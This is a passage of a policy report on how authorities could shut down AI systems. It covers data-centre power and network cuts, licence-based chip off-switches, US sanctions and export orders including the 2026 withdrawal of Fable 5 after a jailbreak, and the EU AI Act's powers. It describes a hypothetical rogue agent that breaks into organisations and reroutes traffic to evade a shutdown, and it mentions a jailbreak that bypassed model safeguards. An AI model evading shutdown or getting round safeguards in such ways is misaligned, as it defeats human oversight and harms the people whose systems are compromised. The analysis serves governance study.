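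A commercial service that spans many sites is harder to stop this way. Axios points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers. Cloud services commonly spread their work across sites so that losing one building does not interrupt service. The developer in the loan example could do the same and keep serving the German lender after a shutdown in Ireland.

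### Cutting the network

Disconnecting a data centre from the internet leaves its machines running but keeps their outputs from reaching anyone outside. In the loan example, the servers in Ireland could still compute an approval but could not send it to the agent program in Frankfurt. The machines would also keep their memory and logs, which investigators could examine.

To disconnect a data centre from the internet without the deployer's cooperation, officials would have to go through the companies that connect it. These include transit providers, which carry traffic between networks, and internet exchanges, where networks meet and swap traffic. Officials would need to list every connection, instruct each company to cut off the data centre, and test from outside to confirm that no traffic gets through.

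A carrier can disable a connection in minutes once it agrees to act, but the whole operation takes as long as the slowest or least cooperative carrier takes. If officials miss one path, even a mobile modem or a satellite terminal, the agent can still use it. Colgan and colleagues also judge the available US legal powers ill-suited to this purpose, untested, or both.

Carriers could instead block only the firm's network addresses, which would spare the other tenants. But an agent that had broken into a neighbouring tenant's machines could send its traffic through them. Blocking the whole building would close this route but also cut off every company inside.

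In the Brown case, a complete block would cut off the agent's model from the hundreds of organisations the agent had broken into. Any ordinary software the agent had left there could keep running without new instructions from the model, so the victims would still need to find and remove it.

### Cutting the power

A utility can cut the power to a data centre in seconds, but the data centre will probably keep running because it has backup systems designed for outages. Batteries power the equipment for the short time it takes generators to start, and the generators can run for as long as they have fuel.

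Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after their grid connections failed. PJM, which operates the grid across 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, has described three occasions when a large amount of demand switched to backup power in the Virginia area supplied by the utility Dominion.

The largest such incident occurred on 22 July 2026. A high-voltage line failed at 7:56 am, and the grid's protective equipment isolated it as designed. Nearby data centres responded to the disturbance by switching to their own generators. The sudden fall in demand raised the grid's voltage, which made more data centres switch. In under two minutes, about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power. That was more than a fifth of the electricity Dominion's area was using, based on figures in Wharton's presentation and Dominion's accompanying slides.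 The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

PJM puts each of the two earlier events, on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025, at about 1,500 megawatts. In 2024 most of the affected data centres stayed on backup power for hours. Power Magazine reports that their equipment counted repeated voltage disturbances and then kept the sites off the grid until someone manually reconnected them.

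Backup power can last even longer. After a substation fire in northern Virginia in summer 2025, data centres ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's newsletter *Data Centers and Outages*, which cites the state's environment department.

These incidents show that data centres that together draw gigawatts can disconnect from the grid and keep running. None of the incidents tested a shutdown order, though. In the PJM events the data centres disconnected themselves, and nobody was trying to stop their generators or fuel deliveries. To stop a site by cutting its power, officials would have to disable its generators too. If they can get into the building to do that, they can switch off the right racks instead.

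During the summer heat of 2026, the US Energy Department let grid operators make data centres switch to their own generators. The purpose was to prevent blackouts, not to shut the data centres down. Spotlight PA (2026) counted six such authorisations for PJM between May and July. BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* explains that the order of 30 June made this a last resort and exempted critical services such as air traffic control and water treatment. In October, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported another such order.

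These orders show that federal officials can get large data centres off the grid, but they rely on generators that would also have to be turned off to shut down an AI system. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* proposes that cities reserve the right to reduce or cut a data centre's energy when they approve it. The proposal is meant for emergencies such as heatwaves, and its aim is to keep homes supplied.

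Some new data centres will depend less on the grid. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines. A utility cannot disconnect a site that generates all its own electricity, so officials would have to act through the site's operator or its gas supplier.

Cutting power to large sites can also harm people who have nothing to do with AI. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, issued a high-level warning about data centres. Roberts (2026), in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*, explains that a sudden drop in data centres' demand can set off problems that grow into widespread blackouts. In the July event, PJM had to reduce generation quickly and took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits.

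Officials who cut off several large data centres at once would cause a similar shock. They could reduce the danger by warning the grid operator first and disconnecting the sites in stages, but this would give the AI system more time. Inside the buildings, every other customer on the same supply, possibly including a hospital, would lose service if the backup failed.

### Chips that need a licence to run

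The controls described so far all depend on knowing where the machines are. Some researchers propose building the control into the chips, so that a chip stops working unless an authority keeps giving it permission. Nobody has deployed this for AI. Ansari rates built-in off-switches as needing further research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for a chip that shuts down unless it regularly receives permission to keep running. Sending an "off" signal would be unreliable, because the owner of a smuggled chip could keep it offline in a shielded room.

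Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Permission works as follows:

1. A security block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is a licence, and it works only for that request.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the chip. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance.
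4. Every operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing a small but essential task, such as addition or routing data.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. The large number of blocks makes tampering difficult because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

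The design would stop a chip slowly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not shut down legitimate users' chips. An authority that decided to stop a chip on Monday morning might therefore have to wait until Wednesday for its licence to run out. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but make accidental shutdowns more likely.

Power cuts would become more effective, however, because a block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip restarts. A chip that lost power even briefly would need a new licence to work again, and the authority could refuse to issue one.

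A licence of this kind applies to the whole chip, so if the rogue agent and a hospital were using the same chip, withholding the licence would cut off both. Petrie suggests that later versions might license only particular models or tasks.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed a simpler version that could be added to existing chips within a year if they already had certain common security features. Manufacturers would deliver it as an update to the chip's firmware, the low-level software that operates it. This version would be more vulnerable to hardware tampering, but Petrie argues that tampering reliably with thousands of chips would be difficult.

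That reply is convincing for a large training run, but much less so for a single agent. Petrie's newer design is also meant mainly to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Someone who wants to keep one agent running might need to unlock only a few.

New chips would also take years to replace old ones. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Chips sold in the meantime would have no built-in switch. Manufacturers may have little reason to add one voluntarily, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says a regulation or treaty would probably have to require it.

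### Checking where a chip is

A chip-location check would be less drastic. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an answer within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow answer doesn't show where the chip is, because it may be far away or on a poor connection. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area.

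Ansari rates the software version of this check as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. He cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could answer the challenges. A version with strong protection against tampering still needs research.

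Location checks were designed mainly to detect chips smuggled in breach of export controls. They could also show which country a chip is in, and therefore which police could enter the building that houses it. They would not reveal what the chip was computing, so officials would still need other evidence that it was running the agent they wanted to stop. Some proposals would also disable a chip that could not prove its location.

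### Who would hold the key

A remote off-switch gives attackers a new target. The Indian Express (2026) reports concern that hackers could take over an AI kill switch, as people have long feared for smartphones. With Petrie's design, an attacker who copied the authoriser's key could issue unlimited licences and keep dangerous systems running, and one who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips.

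Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to approve each use of a key. These are sensible precautions, but a fault in the security blocks could still shut down legitimate users, and a software update can't fix a permanently wired circuit.

The authoriser might also misuse the switch. A government that could refuse licences might threaten to shut down another country's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the engineering problems, and rates remote disablement as politically speculative. He expects many states to find that concentration of power unacceptable.

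The usual reply is to share the key among several governments, but the result depends on which decisions need their agreement. If every government must approve each licence, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing to sign. Requiring unanimous agreement for a shutdown would instead let a single government block the shutdown of a dangerous system. A majority rule avoids both problems, though a foreign buyer would still have to trust a group of other states with its computers.

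Foreign buyers could refuse these terms and look for chips without a switch. They have few alternatives for now, because a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States dominate advanced chip manufacturing. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, and that developing the controls would take about as long as governments have left to impose them.

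## Orders from the country that governs the supplier

A government that can give orders to the company running a model can cut off access to it without an off-switch inside the chips. In the loan example, US officials could end the German lender's access just by giving orders to the American developer.

The lender's contract would be little help. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let Anthropic suspend a customer if the law prohibits Anthropic from providing the service, without owing anything for the customer's losses.

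In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) traces the United States' power to cut off foreign users mainly to its sanctions and export control laws. Broadly, sanctions apply to named people and organisations, while export controls apply to products.

### Sanctions

Most US sanctions rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and signs an order describing whom the government may target. The Treasury Department then usually chooses the targets and publishes their names. From that moment, American companies and citizens need Treasury's permission to do business with anyone on the list.

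The US Treasury does not warn the targets of its sanctions, because they could use the time to move their money. Targets can ask Treasury to remove them from the sanctions list or sue in a US court, but the sanctions normally stay in force in the meantime.

If the US Treasury put the German lender on its sanctions list, every American company would have to stop doing business with it. The lender would lose access to the model and could not switch to another American one. It might also lose its server in Frankfurt, if an American cloud company owned the server. The developer's other customers would not be affected.

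A sanctioned customer might argue that the law protects its access to a model, because the Act bars the president from restricting "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that a model and its outputs arguably qualify. But Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

The best-known cutoff of this kind involved email. In February 2025 the US sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. News reports later said that Khan had lost access to his email account, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. According to Chavez, the company later corrected this testimony, after reporting indicated that Microsoft had warned the court that it would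 lose service entirely unless it cut Khan off.

If that reporting is right, the court may have disabled the account itself, but only under a threat to everyone else's email. Either way, the account was disabled because the US government had sanctioned one man and an American supplier feared breaking the law. The US government did not have to order the court to do anything.

Even a proposed measure can have this effect. In February 2026 Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. Chavez reports that MBaer went into liquidation the next day, and Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already fighting a Swiss order revoking its licence, so the American proposal was not the only threat to the bank.

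### Export controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes a list of goods, software and technology that companies may not send to certain places without a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications. The controls still apply after a product is exported, so a foreign company that bought a controlled American chip may also need a licence to resell it.

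Commerce can also skip the published list and send a single company a private notice, known as an "is informed" letter. Once the company receives the letter, it needs a licence for the transactions described there. Just Security reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

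A company that objects to an order has few quick ways to resist it. The Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, so the company generally has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. Meanwhile, it must obey or risk criminal and civil penalties.

An export control on the developer's model would affect the German lender differently from a sanction. It could cut off thousands of other foreign customers at once, but the lender could switch to another American model the same afternoon.

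### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic introduced its Mythos models in April 2026. They were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered them only through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations that wanted to repair their own systems.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes growing distrust between the company and the government over this programme. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, the government asked it to cut off a telecommunications company and it quickly did so, so at that stage a request was enough to end one customer's access.

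On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June and then spoke to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

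The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat.

At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 pm Anthropic had withdrawn both models from all users.

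According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not cover Americans, who lost access only because the company could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that verified its customers' identities could have obeyed the same order while cutting off far fewer people. Better checks would protect American users, but they would also reduce the harm to the US from orders against foreigners, which might make the government more willing to issue them.

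Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as citing "significant progress" and saying that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

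Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's promises to give the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it wrongly flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic does not say which of these steps Commerce required.

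Although the legal controls had ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations, not to everyone who had used it before. It said it was still coordinating with the government about other partners.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argues that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also persuaded Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could also write that code, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5.

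Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

The administration described a more serious danger. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Kessler testified that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". None of these statements included test results to compare with Anthropic's.

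Anthropic has a commercial interest in its conclusion, but its tests are good evidence that this jailbreak was minor. They don't show whether someone could find a worse one. Fable's safeguards were all that kept the public from Mythos-level hacking abilities, and Anthropic itself expected people to eventually find broad ways to bypass them. An official might reasonably have seen a minor flaw found days after release as a sign of worse to come.

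That concern is hard to reconcile with how the episode ended. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials had insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for now. The Commerce Department eventually lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked one bypass technique and promised to cooperate more closely. Either the original danger was narrower than officials had suggested, or they valued the promises more than the fix.

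### The unsettled legal basis

Commerce did not publish its letter of 12 June, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later. The letter cites two legal provisions but leaves out most of the reasoning. Perez, writing in October, still describes the directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated.

One legal ground lets the US government impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The restriction applied to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, so it covered a British hospital as well as a Chinese intelligence agency. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls using these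 grounds so broadly unprecedented.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the missing reasoning (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations and asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's requirements for consultation and public notice, and who would decide when to restore access.

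A more basic legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives only answers and the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown points to three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered remote access.

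Commerce applied the order to foreigners inside the US through its "deemed export" rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the US as an export to that person's home country. The rule clearly could apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights, but it is much less obvious that it applies to a foreign student who asks Fable a question.

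One argument in Commerce's favour, considered in Harvard Law Review, is that access to a model might gradually give away its technology. A rival could ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. But the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs, even though people can work backwards from them to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests instead that some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves count as controlled technology. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate them from the rest.

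Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have little left to decide. An order that lasts less than three weeks can do most of its damage before a judge rules on whether it was lawful.

### Cutting off a service and demanding its data

European politicians often discuss these cutoffs together with American access to their data. Chavez separates the two, calling the power to cut off service the "kill switch" and the power to obtain data the "long arm". Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can use ordinary legal process to make an American provider hand over data it controls abroad. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, they can make the provider secretly help them surveil foreigners abroad.

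A demand for data leaves the AI system running. If US prosecutors obtained the German lender's loan files from an American cloud company, applicants in São Paulo would still get their decisions, and the lender might never learn of the demand. If the company instead cut off its service, the lender would notice at once, but no files would be disclosed.

The defences differ too. The lender can encrypt its stored files and keep the key, so the cloud company can hand over only scrambled data, but encryption won't keep a model available after the US orders its developer to withdraw it. European rules that favour local ownership of cloud services address both powers, but Chavez doubts that the rules can remove either while those services depend on American chips, software or models.

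### Whether the power needs rules

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the legal authority for the June order plausible but objects that Commerce applied no known standard. He argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should define when it may do so and through what process.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the June letter arrived. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration had responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the models, and Anthropic was fighting part of that response in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. This does not prove that Commerce acted out of spite, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell a safety decision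 from a political one.

Anthropic wrote on the night of the withdrawal that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Kessler defended the government's discretion before Congress, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The best argument for his position is that discretion is faster. Officials acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon, while a formal rule can take months. A published threshold might also miss an unforeseen danger, or help a developer stay just below the limit.

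These are good reasons to let officials act first and explain later, but not to withhold the explanation after the emergency has passed. Discretion also gives officials influence well beyond the orders they issue. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the administration's voluntary process for reviewing new models. Perez points out that the executive order that created this process expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

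Chavez wants the US to limit its own power to cut off access, at least for allies and trusted partners that meet its security requirements. It could cut them off only for specific reasons, such as sanctions evasion, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. Officials would ordinarily have to name their legal authority, give notice and allow time to fix the problem. They would try lesser measures before a full cutoff, and AI systems that support essential services such as health care would keep running. If officials were worried about a model's capabilities, they would have to choose the narrowest restriction that addressed the concern.

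The June order would probably have failed that last test, since it covered every foreigner when the concern was cyberattacks. The notice requirement might have made less difference, because Chavez would allow a faster procedure in narrowly defined emergencies, and officials believed they were in one. For his limits to work, someone outside the department would need to check that an emergency was real.

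The US has accepted such restraint before. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to degrade it. No comparable technical change would end the US government's power over AI companies. Chavez suggests writing the limits into technology export deals first and later into law, because a new president could quickly revoke an executive promise and would still have the power to cut off allies.

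### Trusted partners and the November chip rule

The June order also cut off American allies, and they raised it with Lutnick at the G7 summit in France a few days later. They discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The Jerusalem Post reports that a source told Reuters the partners could be countries or companies. The scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended on 17 June, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

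Lutnick used the same phrase in his second letter for organisations he had approved individually. He also reserved the right to change the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. An approved partner could therefore regain access and later lose it again.

Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by July the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). These choices mostly concern new models, but a government that decides who can use a model can also ask its developer to remove a user.

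Commerce claimed a broader power over computing in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that a data centre's operator must also get a licence if it later starts serving such companies. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days.

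US officials can therefore now threaten to interrupt AI systems that a Chinese company runs in, say, Malaysia, because they have legal authority over the chips, even though neither the company nor the data centre is American. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules.

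The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. The rule could disrupt a large commercial service, but one agent running on a few chips would fall far below the threshold.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule formally removed an earlier control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. It deals with access to chips and does not settle when Commerce may restrict remote use of a model such as Fable 5.

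### China and other supplier countries

Chinese law gives the government a similar power. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers services as well as goods and technology, and officials can require a licence for an unlisted item by notifying the exporter that the item may endanger national security. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reports that Beijing, like Washington, is tightening control over frontier models. However, there is no well-documented case of China using the law to withdraw a running model from foreign users.

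Such an order would work against a Chinese company that runs its model on its own machines. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and for those the order would do little beyond stopping future updates.

Britain could use the Export Control Act 2002, which does not mention AI but applies to some software and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to Mondaq, the Act would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home, though it could cause trouble for the company's staff abroad. For now, British export controls would also interrupt few AI systems in other countries, because most foreign customers rely on American suppliers.

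## Orders from the country where the system is used

A country with no authority over an AI system's developer or servers can still give orders to the people and companies that use the system on its territory. It can order them to stop using it, bar the supplier from its market, make internet companies block the service, impose fines, or forbid anyone to rely on the system's decisions.

How much this achieves depends on whom the country can reach. The lender in the loan example is in Germany, so Brazil has to act through the payment service and any money the lender keeps in Brazil. If the lender were a Brazilian bank, Brazil's financial regulators could order it to stop using the model, whether or not the American developer agreed.

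### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies to many companies outside the EU. Under *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, with the latest amendments), it covers any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers deployers in the EU, and foreign providers and deployers if the system's output "is used" in the EU.

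The German lender is a deployer in the EU, so the Act covers it even though its applicants live in Brazil. Its agent would probably count as high-risk, the category with the strictest rules for permitted systems. An example from the European Commission is a system that assesses whether someone can get a loan to buy an apartment.

A lender in São Paulo with no European office might use the same model to assess applicants in Germany. The Act would cover this lender too, because its decisions take effect in the EU, but German officials could not enter its premises. The Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, but does not require this of foreign deployers such as this lender.

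The EU AI Act is less clear about output that reaches the EU by accident. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points out that a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article requires only that the output be used there. The article is the binding text, so a foreign company could fall under the Act without planning to. A court might still use the recital to read the article more narrowly.

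The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so regulators cannot use it to stop them.

### Duties on providers and deployers

Several provisions require companies to be able to stop a high-risk system, or to actually stop it, before any official gets involved. *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it disregard or reverse its output and halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Both abilities are required only where "appropriate and proportionate".

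Article 14 governs design, so a bank could have a loan agent with a well-designed stop button and never use it. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26(5), the lender, as deployer, must suspend use and tell both the provider and the regulator if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU, a website about these duties, adds that a deployer cannot pass them to its supplier by contract.

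Under both articles, the company is the first to judge its own system. "Reason to think" is still a more useful test than actual belief, because a regulator could later show that the lender had received hundreds of complaints and carried on. That evidence would help justify a fine, but it would come too late to help the applicants.

Neither duty would necessarily stop the American developer's model. If the lender built the loan agent itself and uses it under its own name, the lender is both provider and deployer. The developer supplies only the general-purpose model inside the agent, and separate rules cover such models.

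### Orders from regulators

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale and in use. *Article 79* in the European Commission's edition sets out what they do when they suspect that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it does not, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority can set the deadline, up to a maximum of 15 working days.
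3. If the company fails to act, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other EU countries. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For practices that the Act bans outright, the period is 30 days.

The Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply of a system, while recall includes taking it out of service or disabling its use. If an authority only withdrew the loan agent, banks that already had it could keep using it.

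The procedure can be quick if the authority is confident of its case. But the evaluation has no deadline, and the EU's general rules on market surveillance normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues an order, except in urgent cases. An agent that decides 1,000 applications a day would decide another 21,000 during the longest deadline, which is three weeks.

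If another EU country objects to a national measure against an AI system, the Commission consults the national authority and the company, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 81 Union Safeguard Procedure*. It then decides whether the measure was justified, normally within six months of the original notification. If it was, the other EU countries must restrict the system too; otherwise, the first country must lift its measure.

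Under Article 80 of the EU AI Act, an authority can challenge a provider that has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. Under Article 82, it can require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

EU countries have less freedom than others to create their own AI restrictions. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as product-safety law that prevents member countries from restricting AI systems in ways it does not authorise. A German authority would therefore need to use the Act's procedure or another EU law, such as data-protection law, to stop the loan agent.

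### The Commission's powers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved supervision of some of the most prominent systems from national authorities to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office now has sole responsibility under the Act for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

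National regulators keep authority over the lender's agent because the lender did not develop the model. To stop ChatGPT, the same regulators would have to ask the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

Once it acts, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority. It can also charge a company that ignores an order up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is at most about €1.4 million a day.

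Under *Article 93*, also in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This goes further than an order against the lender because it affects everyone in the EU who uses the model. The article calls this a "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

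The fine matters because the Commission has no technical control over a model on American servers. It can only make refusal expensive.

### Which powers already apply

The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It did not postpone the procedure for restricting dangerous systems.

| Provision | Who must or may act | Applies from |
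|---|---|---|
| Article 5: banned practices | Providers and deployers must not engage in them | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the new bans on sexual images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| Articles 79 to 82: correction, withdrawal, recall | National regulators, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93: restriction of a general-purpose model | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
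| Articles 14, 20 and 26(5): stop function, correction, suspension of use | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Regulators have been able to recall systems that break the Act since August 2026, but few of its rules apply to credit systems until December 2027. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the procedure is for high-risk systems that present a risk, banned practices, and systems that present a risk and breach the transparency rules. For now, regulators can realistically use it only against the last two groups.

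Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully supplies a credit system before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. New copies of the same system are also exempt. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. An agent built on a commercial model might lose the exemption sooner, because developers often retire old models. But whether replacing the model counts as a significant change of design will depend on the case.

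No widely reported case of stopping an AI system has yet relied on Articles 79 to 82 or Article 93. Perez points out that neither the American order against Anthropic nor Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents used law made for AI.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

European data-protection law already covers part of this gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, bars companies from making decisions about people based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

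A company may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

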